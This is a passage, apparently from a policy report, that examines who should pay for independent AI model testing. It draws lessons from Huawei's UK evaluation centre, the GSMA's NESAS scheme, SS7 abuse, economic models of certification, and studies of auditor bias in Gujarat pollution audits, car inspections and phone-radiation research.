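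In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected to the centre's "self-policing arrangement", which it considered highly unlikely to provide the required assurance, or to be seen to provide it (quoted in the official response, UK Government, 2013). The committee had assumed that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, ran the centre, and it wanted GCHQ to employ the staff.

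The national security adviser reviewed this and disagreed. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) explains that Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would make it harder for anyone not employed by Huawei to get access to code and engineers. The adviser accepted that the arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest and proposed to control them by changing who supervised the centre.

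The government created an oversight board in 2014, chaired by a senior GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy. Other members came from government departments, operators and Huawei. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the decision when members disagreed. GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's senior staff, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the yearly programme of work. The government paid the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to audit each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering.

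When the centre found a fault, it normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If the fault was nationally significant, the centre could delay telling Huawei so that the operators could protect themselves first, as it did in 2019.

### What the two evaluations found

The board's public reports for 2018 to 2021 each cover the previous calendar year.

| Report | Products evaluated | Main findings |
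|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | Staff could not match the code they tested to the software in use; important third-party software would soon lose support |
| 2019 | 39 | Several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues; no material progress on earlier problems |
| 2020 | 42 | Critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment; five versions of one 5G base station across four operators |
| 2021 | 24 | Good progress on particular faults; no overall improvement in the quality of the software |

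The mismatch in the first row cast doubt on all the centre's other work. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* explains that Huawei had earlier sent only part of the source code, and that its engineers could not reliably build the same program from the same code. The staff might therefore have been inspecting one program while the networks ran another. The Strategist's *Huawei* concluded that much of the testing might be irrelevant to the products in use. By the end of 2019 the centre could confirm that the source code matched the finished program for eight product builds, which answers the objection for those builds.

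The most detailed evidence concerns the LTE eNodeB, a 4G base station. In 2018 the centre compared two successive versions of the base station's software, expecting the later one to show Huawei's improvements. The board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) gives the results for OpenSSL, a free encryption library. A well-maintained product would include one copy of OpenSSL, in a current version. The earlier software contained 70 full copies in four versions, and the later software contained six copies in two versions. Despite this progress, the later software still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

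The staff also counted the software's calls to functions that Huawei's own rules banned because they can corrupt memory. On a circuit board that handled outside traffic, the banned versions made up 11% of the calls to one family of functions and 22% of those to another. Some code gave a banned function the name of a safe one. The oversight board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

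In the board's report for 2020, the NCSC still saw "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. It was describing careless work that any capable attacker might exploit, and it did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

Huawei did much better under NESAS. The GSMA announced that Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and ZTE had all completed the audit of their processes (TelecomTV, *GSMA announces progress on network equipment security assurance scheme*). Product tests were to follow, according to TechRadar's 2020 article *Huawei passes first phase of GSMA 5G security tests*. MyJoyOnline's *Huawei 5G passes GSMA's Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* reports that Huawei's 5G base station, several parts of its core network and the LTE eNodeB later passed.

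### Did they examine the same thing?

Both evaluations covered the LTE eNodeB, but probably in different software releases. NESAS requires a vendor to pass a process audit before a product test, so its laboratory most likely tested a later release than the two the centre compared in 2018. Huawei may have fixed some of the faults in between.

The two evaluations also had different aims. The laboratory ran a published list of tests to see whether the product met set requirements, whereas the centre's staff read the source code and looked for any weakness they could find. A base station can reject every bad password on a laboratory's list and still contain 70 copies of an encryption library. Both results can be correct, because NESAS did not test for the faults the centre found.

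The process audit overlaps more with the centre's criticism of Huawei's engineering. NESAS auditors checked whether Huawei had adequate development processes and followed them. In the same period, the centre found that developers were breaking Huawei's own coding rules. Some of the difference may come from looking at different product teams, since the NCSC considered Huawei's practices inconsistent between teams. NESAS's requirements may also have been less demanding than the NCSC's. Even so, an operator that saw only the published audit summary would have had little warning of the problems the centre was reporting to British operators.

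Who paid does not seem to explain the difference, since Huawei paid for the centre and presumably for the NESAS audit too. The centre differed in other ways. A government body approved its choice of products and the appointment of its leaders, its staff could work on one company's code for years, and its findings went to operators without Huawei's permission. Huawei's executives on the board also joined the board's unanimous approval of the reports, so the findings are hard to dismiss as politics, despite the American campaign against the company at the time.

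The comparison still rests on one manufacturer and one unusual centre. The centre never examined Ericsson or Nokia, so it could not show that Huawei's software was worse than theirs. The arrangement also depended on a government with strong reasons for suspicion and a manufacturer that badly wanted to stay in the market.

The supervision also did not remove all of Huawei's influence. The board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's choice of which products the centre examined. Huawei was also late delivering six of nine requested pieces of hardware that year, though the board thought the delays had done no harm.

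The operators did not always act on the centre's work either. One installed a Huawei text-message system despite problems with its evaluation. The operator expected to upgrade to a version the centre could assess but, according to the 2018 report, had not yet done so. In July 2020 the government told operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027 because new American sanctions would make Huawei's future products harder to assess. The hundreds of faults found over the previous years had led to repairs and warnings but not a ban.

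A deployers' consortium could copy much of the design. Developers might give more access to testers on their own premises and payroll than to outsiders, and the consortium could choose the staff, set the programme and receive the results directly. But it would lack GCHQ's authority if a developer refused to cooperate. Public reporting would also need protection. No report on the Huawei centre has appeared since 2021, and Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* attributes this to a decision by the minister responsible at the time.

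### The case for NESAS, and its place in Europe

The GSMA describes NESAS as a common baseline to which operators and governments can add their own requirements. It acknowledges that no evaluation can prove there is no hidden backdoor. The NESAS tests are public, and laboratories must document them well enough for someone else to repeat them. Only the auditor sees the manufacturer's internal processes, which makes manufacturers more willing to take part.

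Staffing is also a strong argument for NESAS. Britain needed about 40 vetted specialists for the products that one manufacturer sold in one country, and few countries could find that many for each supplier. NESAS gives a small operator some evidence when it might otherwise have only the manufacturer's word. All four of the largest manufacturers complete the scheme, so it does little to help an operator choose among them, but it may have led each of them to improve before the auditors arrived. The GSMA has no obligation to publish failed audits, so outsiders cannot tell how often manufacturers made such improvements.

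The GSMA designed NESAS so that governments could turn it into a certification scheme by adding an official body to issue certificates. Germany's federal cybersecurity office did this in 2022 with a national programme. In 2021 the European Commission had asked ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to prepare a certification scheme for 5G networks, and ENISA took NESAS as one of its starting points. Such schemes use the industry's tests and audit methods but add a certifier that does not depend on manufacturers for its income. A consortium of companies that deploy AI could likewise write tests that a regulator might later adopt. Adoption would give the tests legal force, and the regulator would not have to start from nothing.

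### SS7 and other operators' customers

NESAS doesn't cover the security of connections between networks, which have one of telecom's oldest weaknesses. Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) is the set of messages that telephone networks exchange to connect calls, deliver texts and find roaming customers. Engineers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s for a small group of national monopolies that trusted one another. A network that receives an SS7 message therefore has no built-in way to verify that the sender is allowed to send it. Someone who gains access through a careless operator in one country can try to locate another operator's customers or divert their calls and texts.

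The German researcher Tobias Engel showed in 2008 that outsiders could use SS7 to locate phones. In 2014 Engel and Karsten Nohl separately showed that outsiders could also intercept calls and texts. Criminals had learned the method by early 2017, when they used a foreign operator's network to divert security codes that German banks had texted to customers, then emptied the customers' accounts.

The GSMA wrote guidance on detecting and blocking suspicious messages, and many operators installed filters. Progress was uneven because the guidance was voluntary and filters cost money. Some operators also earned money by leasing their network addresses to other companies, which could then send SS7 messages under the operator's name. Much of the harm fell on people who had never been the operator's customers and so could not punish it by leaving. This external harm arose within the industry itself,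 and a consortium of AI deployers could face the same problem if a member with weak safeguards let outsiders misuse a model against other people.

The GSMA responded to the leasing with a code of conduct in 2023. Ofcom, the British telecom regulator, concluded that voluntary measures were not enough. In April 2025, more than 16 years after Engel's first demonstration, it banned new leases of British network addresses and gave operators a year to end most of the existing ones.

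## Economic theory: when buyers will pay for honest tests

Operators have kept GCF going for 25 years because dropped calls drive customers away, yet many were slow to filter SS7 messages that mostly hurt other operators' customers. Much of the difference arises because a group of buyers has reason to pay for a test only if it saves the group's own members more than it costs. When a fault also harms outsiders, the members may save too little to justify paying for a test, even if the total savings to members and outsiders exceed its cost.

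Suppose n deployers use the same model. Testing it costs C a year and has a chance p each year of catching a fault that would otherwise cost each deployer L and cause external harm E.

- A lone deployer gains if p × L > C.
- The group gains if p × n × L > C.
- Society gains if p × (n × L + E) > C.

These formulas leave out false alarms and delayed launches, and they assume that members act on a bad result.

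### Two tests for forty deployers

Suppose 40 deployers would each lose $8 million from a fault, and a year of testing costs $10 million. A data-leak test checks whether the model shows one customer's records to another. It has a 30% chance of catching such a fault in a given year, and the deployers bear all the harm because they have to compensate their customers. A pathogen test checks whether the model gives strangers real help in making a disease agent. It has only a 2% chance of catching a fault, but a missed fault would do $1 billion of harm to outsiders. In this case, each deployer would lose its $8 million by taking its services down and replacing the model.

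| | Data-leak test | Pathogen test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a fault (p) | 30% | 2% |
| External harm (E) | None | $1 billion |
| Yearly gain to a lone deployer | $2.4 million | $0.16 million |
| Yearly gain to all 40 deployers | $96 million | $6.4 million |
| Yearly gain to society | $96 million | $26.4 million |
| Yearly cost (C) | $10 million | $10 million |

For the deployers as a group, the data-leak test is worth almost ten times what it costs, but no single deployer would buy it, so it is the best case for a consortium. For society, the pathogen test is worth more than twice what it costs, but the deployers would lose $3.6 million a year by paying for it.

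At these prices the group should pay for any test with more than about a 3.1% chance of catching a fault. When outsiders have $1 billion at stake, society gains from any test with more than about a 0.8% chance. A consortium that looked only at its members' interests would skip the tests between those two thresholds. It would also have to guess each test's chance, because nobody can measure a 2% chance for a fault that has never occurred. If the members guessed 4% for the pathogen test, it would save them $12.8 million on average and they would pay for it.

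### Making deployers answer for harm to outsiders

Legal liability would make the deployers pay for some of the external harm. If their share were s, the group would gain from a test when p × (n × L + s × E) > C. For the pathogen test, s has to exceed 18%, so the deployers would need to expect to pay more than $180 million of the $1 billion.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken this effect. A deployer with a flat premium has less reason to care about testing, because the insurer pays for the damage. But an insurer that covered all 40 deployers would face all their claims at once, so it could afford to fund the test or charge less for tested models, as insurers in some other industries have done. It would still count only the harm its customers were liable for.

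The European Union's rules on defective products will soon cover more of this harm. The rules have let consumers claim compensation since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, and the Union updated them in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law. AI agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news article, explains that a company selling one under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault. That includes a deployer whose agent runs on another company's model.

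The directive does not make the company liable for money that people lose. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses its agent causes. If other banks do the same, they will lose less from a faulty model and have less reason to pay even for tests of ordinary faults. The directive may also give deployers little reason to pay for the pathogen test, since a victim would probably struggle to show which deployer's service the attacker had used.

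The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules in a debate in October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). One Green member wanted the rules to cover AI testing and development too. A leading centre-right member answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its general AI law. The act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

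A new law would also have to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discusses this difficulty in Jahangir's podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). The division matters for a consortium because a law that made only developers pay would give them more reason to accept outside tests but would not change deployers' incentives. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That framework would seem to apply mainly to developers.

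### Free riding

Deployers may fail to pay even for the data-leak test. If all 40 share the cost, each pays $250,000 and saves $2.4 million. But if one drops out, the others can still run the test for about $256,000 each, and the one that left gets a safer model without paying. Every member has the same incentive to drop out.

The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in 1965. *collective action* (Olson 2008), his short restatement for an economics dictionary, assumes that members are rational and self-interested, and that nobody can exclude those who did not contribute from the benefit. Each member of a large group then has little reason to contribute, because its share of the benefit is small and its contribution hardly affects whether the group succeeds.

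Small groups can do better. Five of the 40 deployers could each pay $2 million for the data-leak test and save $2.4 million. If one of them left, the remaining four would save only $9.6 million, less than the test's $10 million cost, so they would not fund it. Each of the five has a reason to stay, even though the other 35 benefit without paying. A consortium might well end up like this, with a few companies paying and many using the results.

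Larger groups need what Olson calls selective incentives: rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer their members certification, referrals and insurance. Farm organisations in several countries deduct dues from the rebates farmers get from cooperatives. A deployers' consortium could similarly reserve its detailed results for members, or negotiate cheaper insurance for them.

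AI only partly fits Olson's assumption about shared benefits. A consortium can keep a report secret, but many deployers use a model that runs on the developer's computers. When the developer fixes a fault in that model, the fix can reach every customer, including those that never paid for a test.

The people at risk from a pathogen are in a much weaker position than the deployers to fund a test. Olson observes that consumers would gain from an organisation that works mainly in their interest, yet there is no major country where most of them belong to one. Future victims of a misused model do not know who they are, so they can hardly pool their money for a test.

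### Sellers choose their certifier

Even a well-funded consortium would have competitors, because a developer that dislikes its test can take its model to another evaluator. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how a seller chooses among certifiers that are more or less sympathetic to sellers. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but buyers trust its endorsement more.

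Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, write a product's value to buyers as U = a + b + c, where a is the strength that everyone can see, b is hidden quality that neither buyers nor the seller know, and c is whatever the seller concedes to buyers, such as free patent licences. The seller picks a certifier and a concession. The certifier then learns b and endorses the product if U + α × π is at least zero, where π is the seller's profit and α is the weight the certifier gives it. A certifier with an α of zero cares only about buyers. Buyers then adopt the product if they expect U to be positive.

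A made-up example shows how much leniency buyers will tolerate. Suppose a is −2, b is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, and there are no concessions. Without a certificate, buyers would refuse the product because its average value to them is −2. A certifier that cared only about buyers would endorse it when b was at least 2, which happens 40% of the time. But the seller can choose a certifier that endorses anything with b above −6, which happens 80% of the time. Half of the endorsed products would then be worse for buyers than no product. Buyers would still break even on average, so they would have no reason to ignore the certificate.

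The seller therefore chooses the most lenient certifier that buyers will still believe. If the product were more attractive to begin with (a = −1), the seller could use a certifier that endorses 90% of cases. This result is awkward for AI because the developers with the best reputations could get away with the easiest tests.

Chiao and colleagues compared the model with the rules of about 60 standards organisations. They scored each organisation from zero to four for friendliness to sellers, with one point each for being a special-interest group, admitting only companies, deciding by simple majority, and having been founded after 1995. Friendlier organisations required fewer concessions from sellers (a correlation of −0.53), and the link was stronger where sellers had many organisations to choose from. The score is crude and the concessions concern patents and disputes, so the study supports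 the idea that sellers shop for a certifier but does not show that tests become laxer.

In the economic model, buyers' doubts limit how lenient a certifier can be, because buyers suffer if the product is bad. This limit fails when the harm falls on other people. A bank that suspects a certifier of using a weak pathogen test may buy the AI model anyway, since the bank's own service will work just as well. A developer's own tests may also tell it more about its product's hidden quality than the economic model assumes. A careful buyer could then treat the choice of a lenient certifier as a warning.

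Certifiers often make such warnings harder to spot by hiding who failed. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, explain that sellers fear the stigma of rejection and that secrecy can increase a certifier's market power. A rejected seller can then move to a less demanding certifier without buyers knowing. A consortium could prevent this by announcing every model it tests before the result is known, though some developers might then refuse to enter.

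### Should the buyer or the seller pay?

A deployers' consortium relies on the idea that buyers should pay for testing, but *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) concludes that sellers should pay for ordinary commercial certification. In its model, the seller knows whether its product is good or poor, the buyer does not, and an honest certifier can reveal the product's quality for a fee.

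Suppose a good product is worth $10 million to the buyer and costs $6 million to make, while a poor one is worth $2 million and costs nothing. If 40% of products are good, the average product is worth $5.2 million. Without testing, buyers will pay no more than that average, which doesn't cover the cost of a good product, so sellers stop making good products.

When sellers pay for certificates, only those with good products buy them. Buyers can infer that a product without a certificate is poor, so they learn whether each product is good, even if nobody tested it.

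When buyers pay for tests, they learn nothing from the absence of one. Some sellers of poor products ask for a high price and hope that nobody checks. Buyers check only some of the time, because if they always checked, no seller would bluff and the checks would be a waste of money. A profit-maximising certifier also gains from uncertainty, since buyers order the most tests when they are unsure of quality. With the numbers above, it would charge $2 million per test. Sellers of good products would then ask $6 million, as would two-thirds of sellers of poor ones. A buyer asked for $6 million would have an even chance of getting a poor product and would order a test two-thirds of the time.

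A large enough subsidy for the tests reverses the conclusion. If buyers can test for free, they need to check only 80% of high-priced products in this example to make bluffing pointless, whereas under the seller-pays system the certifier tests every good product. If each test costs $1 million to run, society is better off with buyers commissioning the tests once they pay less than about $610,000 for each. A consortium that covered its laboratory costs from membership fees and charged nothing per test would meet that condition.

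Stahl and Strausz apply this result to consumer organisations such as Germany's state-subsidised Stiftung Warentest. It used to order test products directly from manufacturers, but found that they manipulated the samples and now buys from shops. A consortium could likewise test the version of a model that ordinary customers get, in addition to using any special access the developer gives it.

AI developers do not know everything their models can do, so the assumption that sellers know their product's quality does not hold. A model without a certificate may come from a developer that has never looked for the fault. The assumption that the certifier is honest is also doubtful. Stahl and Strausz's general result in *Who Should Pay for Certification?* (2011) holds only "as long as certification is truthful". They find this assumption reasonable for car parts, where suppliers request about 80%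 of the tests, because parts that fail later expose a dishonest certifier. A worthless pathogen test could go undetected for years. For credit ratings, they accept that buyers should pay if the certifier is much more likely to favour the seller when the seller pays.

An honest certifier can also leave buyers poorly informed. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, find that a certifier benefits most when only some sellers learn their own quality. A buyer then cannot tell whether a seller without a certificate is hiding a bad result or was never tested. A regulator who wanted buyers to know as much as possible would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would get certified and buyers would be more suspicious of those who didn't. By the same reasoning, deployers may learn more from a rough test that nearly every developer accepts than from a precise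 one that most developers avoid.

### Agreeing on what to test

Members also have to agree on the test itself. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model a committee's choice between two rival proposals as a war of attrition. Each side knows the quality of its own proposal but not of the other's, and neither can offer a compromise or pay the other to give in.

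The side with the better proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer, and the committee ends up with the better standard. But holding out causes delay, which grows with what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, v. This is the difference between the winner's and the loser's share of the benefits, divided by the loser's share. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the weaker proposal has quality q, a fraction (1 − q²)^v of the standard's value is left after the delay. Most of the value can therefore be lost when both proposals are strong. When q is 0.8, 36% of the value is left if the winner gets twice as much as the loser, and 77% is left if the winner gets a quarter more.

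A neutral party can sometimes improve on this by ending the contest after a set time and choosing a proposal at random, even if it knows nothing about the proposals. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a government deadline, a neutral member with the deciding vote, or a very large customer could do this. But neutral members may not attend. Taking part costs a medium-sized or large user about $50,000 a year per standards organisation, according to an estimate they cite, so companies with something to gain tend to be over-represented.

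The model assumes that both sides prefer either proposal to having no standard. This seems reasonable for a radio design, since nobody can sell phones without one. The assumption fails for a safety test if a developer would rather have no test than a strict one. That developer can keep selling its AI model while the committee argues, so it loses nothing by waiting, and the better proposal may never win. A consortium could avoid the problem by denying developers a vote, or by having members stop buying new AI models until a test is in place, though deployers would find the purchasing ban expensive.

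### Why deployers might pay anyway

These models may be too pessimistic about testing for ordinary faults, because they mostly treat testing as a single transaction, whereas members of a consortium would deal with one another every year. A deployer that skipped its $250,000 fee for the data-leak test might be shut out the following year and lose a net benefit of $2.15 million. Even a very short-sighted company would pay, provided exclusion actually deprived it of that benefit.

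Deployers also differ in size. A deployer with more than about $33 million at stake would gain from running the data-leak test alone, and smaller deployers could use its results. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small", but the test still gets run. A deployer would need more than $500 million at stake to gain from running the pathogen test alone, and few companies could lose that much from having to replace a model.

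A certifier's reputation is another safeguard, because buyers who find faults in certified models will stop trusting the certificate. This works best when faults come to light often. If there were a 30% chance each year of a data leak coming to light, a certifier that did no real testing would be exposed about once every three years. If the chance were 2%, as it might be for a pathogen fault, that would happen about once every 50 years, and the certifier could collect fees for decades before anyone noticed.

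Deployers also have reputations to lose. If customers abandoned every company that used a model implicated in an epidemic, each deployer would lose more than the $8 million in the example. An extra loss of just over $4.5 million each would make the pathogen test worth buying for the group. This works only if the public can trace the epidemic to the model and the deployers take that possibility seriously before it has ever happened.

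## Experiments and statistics on who pays the tester

Economic theory gives reasons to expect that testers will favour whoever hires them, but it does not establish by how much. The best measurement comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed the rules for about half of a group of factories and kept them the same for the rest. Studies of car inspectors, factory auditors and phone-radiation research suggest the same bias, though other explanations are harder to rule out.

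### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A 1996 court order requires highly polluting plants in Gujarat to send a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water. The system's safeguards limited each team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and they allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

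The reports were still unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit. Most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The researchers and the regulator ran an experiment on all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed an audit from a private firm. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones.

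| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid whatever price it had agreed | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Little oversight | Engineering colleges measured 20% of the readings again, without warning |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

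The bonus depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants that were still under the old rules. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the limit. Many of the reported figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

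The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that range.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

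Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off the power when a reading was more than ten times the limit. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Honest reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report had serious consequences. A deployers' consortium would have to impose those consequences itself.

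### Four changes at once

The sample was too small to test each change separately, so every plant under the new rules got all of them, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors whom nobody checks can pocket a higher fee without doing better work. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checks. An auditor assigned at random cannot do the work if the fee does not cover it.

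There is some evidence about individual parts of the new rules. When the bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the trend at the other plants. This suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time. Weaker evidence suggests that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after a repeat check on one of their other clients.

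The experiment cannot isolate the effect of who pays, because the fee nearly doubled when plants stopped paying auditors directly and lost the right to choose them. A consortium that billed deployers but let developers pick the laboratory would copy only one of these changes, and nobody knows whether that change works alone.

The old system was also unusually bad. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers beforehand that the audit reports were unreliable. So the same reform would probably achieve less among accredited laboratories that already do most of their work properly.

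Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that officials were still reviewing audit reports themselves instead of sending someone to repeat the measurements. Without repeat measurements, it is hard to tell whether Gujarat's auditors have stayed honest. The pollution boards of two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but made no changes.

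India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors but leave the audit fee to later guidelines. The rules also say an auditor's tasks include audits assigned by the company behind a project, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment.

### Car inspectors and factory auditors

New York State fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test, but drivers choose which garage does it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 testing facilities between 2007 and 2010. About 93% of tests ended in a pass. Each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, so roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect grew slightly when the researchers controlled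 for the car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood.

Garages have a financial motive to pass cars. Drivers whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A loyal customer can bring in thousands of dollars in repairs, whereas the test cost $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere.

The researchers inferred cheating from pass rates. Garages with more neighbours might have been more lenient because dense neighbourhoods differ in other ways, or because garages learn tricks from each other. But facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of utilities and city governments, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours, which makes competition for customers the most likely explanation. Leniency also rose most for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate.

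A fixed price therefore did not ensure reliable tests, because customers could still choose another tester. Schemes that license several AI testers and let developers choose among them could have the same problem.

Factory audits more closely resemble the relationship between deployers and developers. Large brands use auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers, and either the brand or the supplier may pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when the team had visited the factory before, had less experience or training, or consisted only of men.

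These results support letting buyers pay, but nobody assigned the payer at random. Buyers may have paid for audits of the factories they trusted least, and those factories may really have had more violations. A factory may also have fixed its problems before a team's second visit.

The finding about repeat visits creates a dilemma for AI testing, because testers who know a model well can examine it more thoroughly but may also grow friendlier with its developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to get to know a client. A consortium could assign one laboratory to a developer for two or three years and have another do the repeat checks.

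### Who paid for research on phone radiation

In the telecom industry, the best evidence on whether funding affects test results comes from research on the health effects of phones. *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) covers 59 experiments, published between 1995 and 2005, in which researchers exposed volunteers to the kind of radiation that phones emit and measured outcomes such as brain activity, hormone levels or performance on mental tests. Huss and colleagues recorded whether each study reported at least one statistically significant effect.

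| Source of money | Studies | Reported an effect | Odds of reporting one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 12 | 4 | 4 to 8 | 0.11 |
| Public bodies or charities | 11 | 9 | 9 to 2 | 1 (baseline) |
| Industry and others | 14 | 10 | 10 to 4 | 0.56 |
| Not stated | 22 | 17 | 17 to 5 | 0.76 |

The odds ratio divides each group's odds by those of the publicly funded studies. For industry-funded studies, the ratio is 0.5 divided by 4.5, or 0.11. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few studies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.78. Two of the researchers reassessed the abstracts and titles without knowing who had funded each study, and reached the same results.

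One reply is that the funders paid for different kinds of research. The typical exposure lasted three hours in industry-funded studies and 20 minutes in publicly funded ones. Five of the 12 industry-funded studies measured hormones and none tested mental performance, whereas three of the 11 publicly funded studies tested mental performance and none measured hormones. The association with funding remained when Huss and colleagues adjusted for study design, quality, exposure and outcomes. However, they could adjust for only one difference at a time, so a combination might still explain part of the gap.

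The odds ratio also does not show which group was closer to the truth. A study that measures many things will often find a "significant" effect by luck. Suppose phones had no effect and each measurement had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. A study with ten measurements, the median for publicly funded studies, would report at least one effect 40% of the time. With 17 or 18 measurements, the median for industry-funded studies, the figure would be almost 60%. In fact, 82% of publicly funded studies and 33% of industry-funded studies reported an effect. Measurements within a study are rarely independent, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that luck alone does not explain the pattern. Industry-funded researchers may have left out awkward results, publicly funded ones may have looked harder for effects, or both.

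In 2010 van Nierop, Huss and colleagues added 75 newer studies and again found that industry-funded ones were the least likely to report effects, though the share of studies reporting effects had fallen over time for every type of funder. Pophof, Burns and colleagues set out the plan for a review funded by the World Health Organization in *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency electromagnetic fields on cognitive performance*. The review's results, published in 2024, suggest that short exposures do not reduce mental performance, though the evidence was stronger for some kinds of test than for others. Some of the early alarms were therefore probably false, but funding can bias research even when the funder's product turns out to be safe.

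### Two programmes with industry money

In January 1993 an American widower said on television that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour. The industry's trade association, CTIA, responded by promising a research programme, later called Wireless Technology Research. It chose the epidemiologist George Carlo to lead the programme and provided more than $25 million over about six years. In 1999 Carlo publicly warned of possible genetic damage and tumours, but the association rejected his reading of the results, and the programme ended with little settled. In 2000 the association agreed to pay for follow-up research under the scientific oversight of the US Food and Drug Administration.

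Britain began its Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research programme in 2001, after an official inquiry recommended more research. Government and industry shared the cost of about £13.6 million. The Department of Health managed the money, and a committee of independent scientists chose and supervised the projects. The programme's final report, in 2014, found no evidence that phone radiation harms health. That finding suited the industry, but the industry had not chosen the people who reached it.

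INTERPHONE, an international study of phones and tumours, received some of its funding through a similar arrangement. According to *Diagnostic radiological examinations and risk of intracranial tumours in adults*, which uses its data, phone manufacturers and the GSM Association gave money to an international cancer charity, which passed it on to the researchers. Published agreements guaranteed the researchers' scientific independence.

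The two national programmes differed in too many ways to show that independent management produces more accurate research. Carlo's warning also suggests that funders do not always get the answer they want. Outsiders could trust the British programme more easily because the companies could not choose its projects or who interpreted them. Among the studies that Huss and colleagues reviewed, those with mixed funding were also the best designed. Eight of these 14 kept both volunteers and assessors from knowing who was being exposed, compared with one of the 12 funded by industry alone.

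### A budget for ten tests

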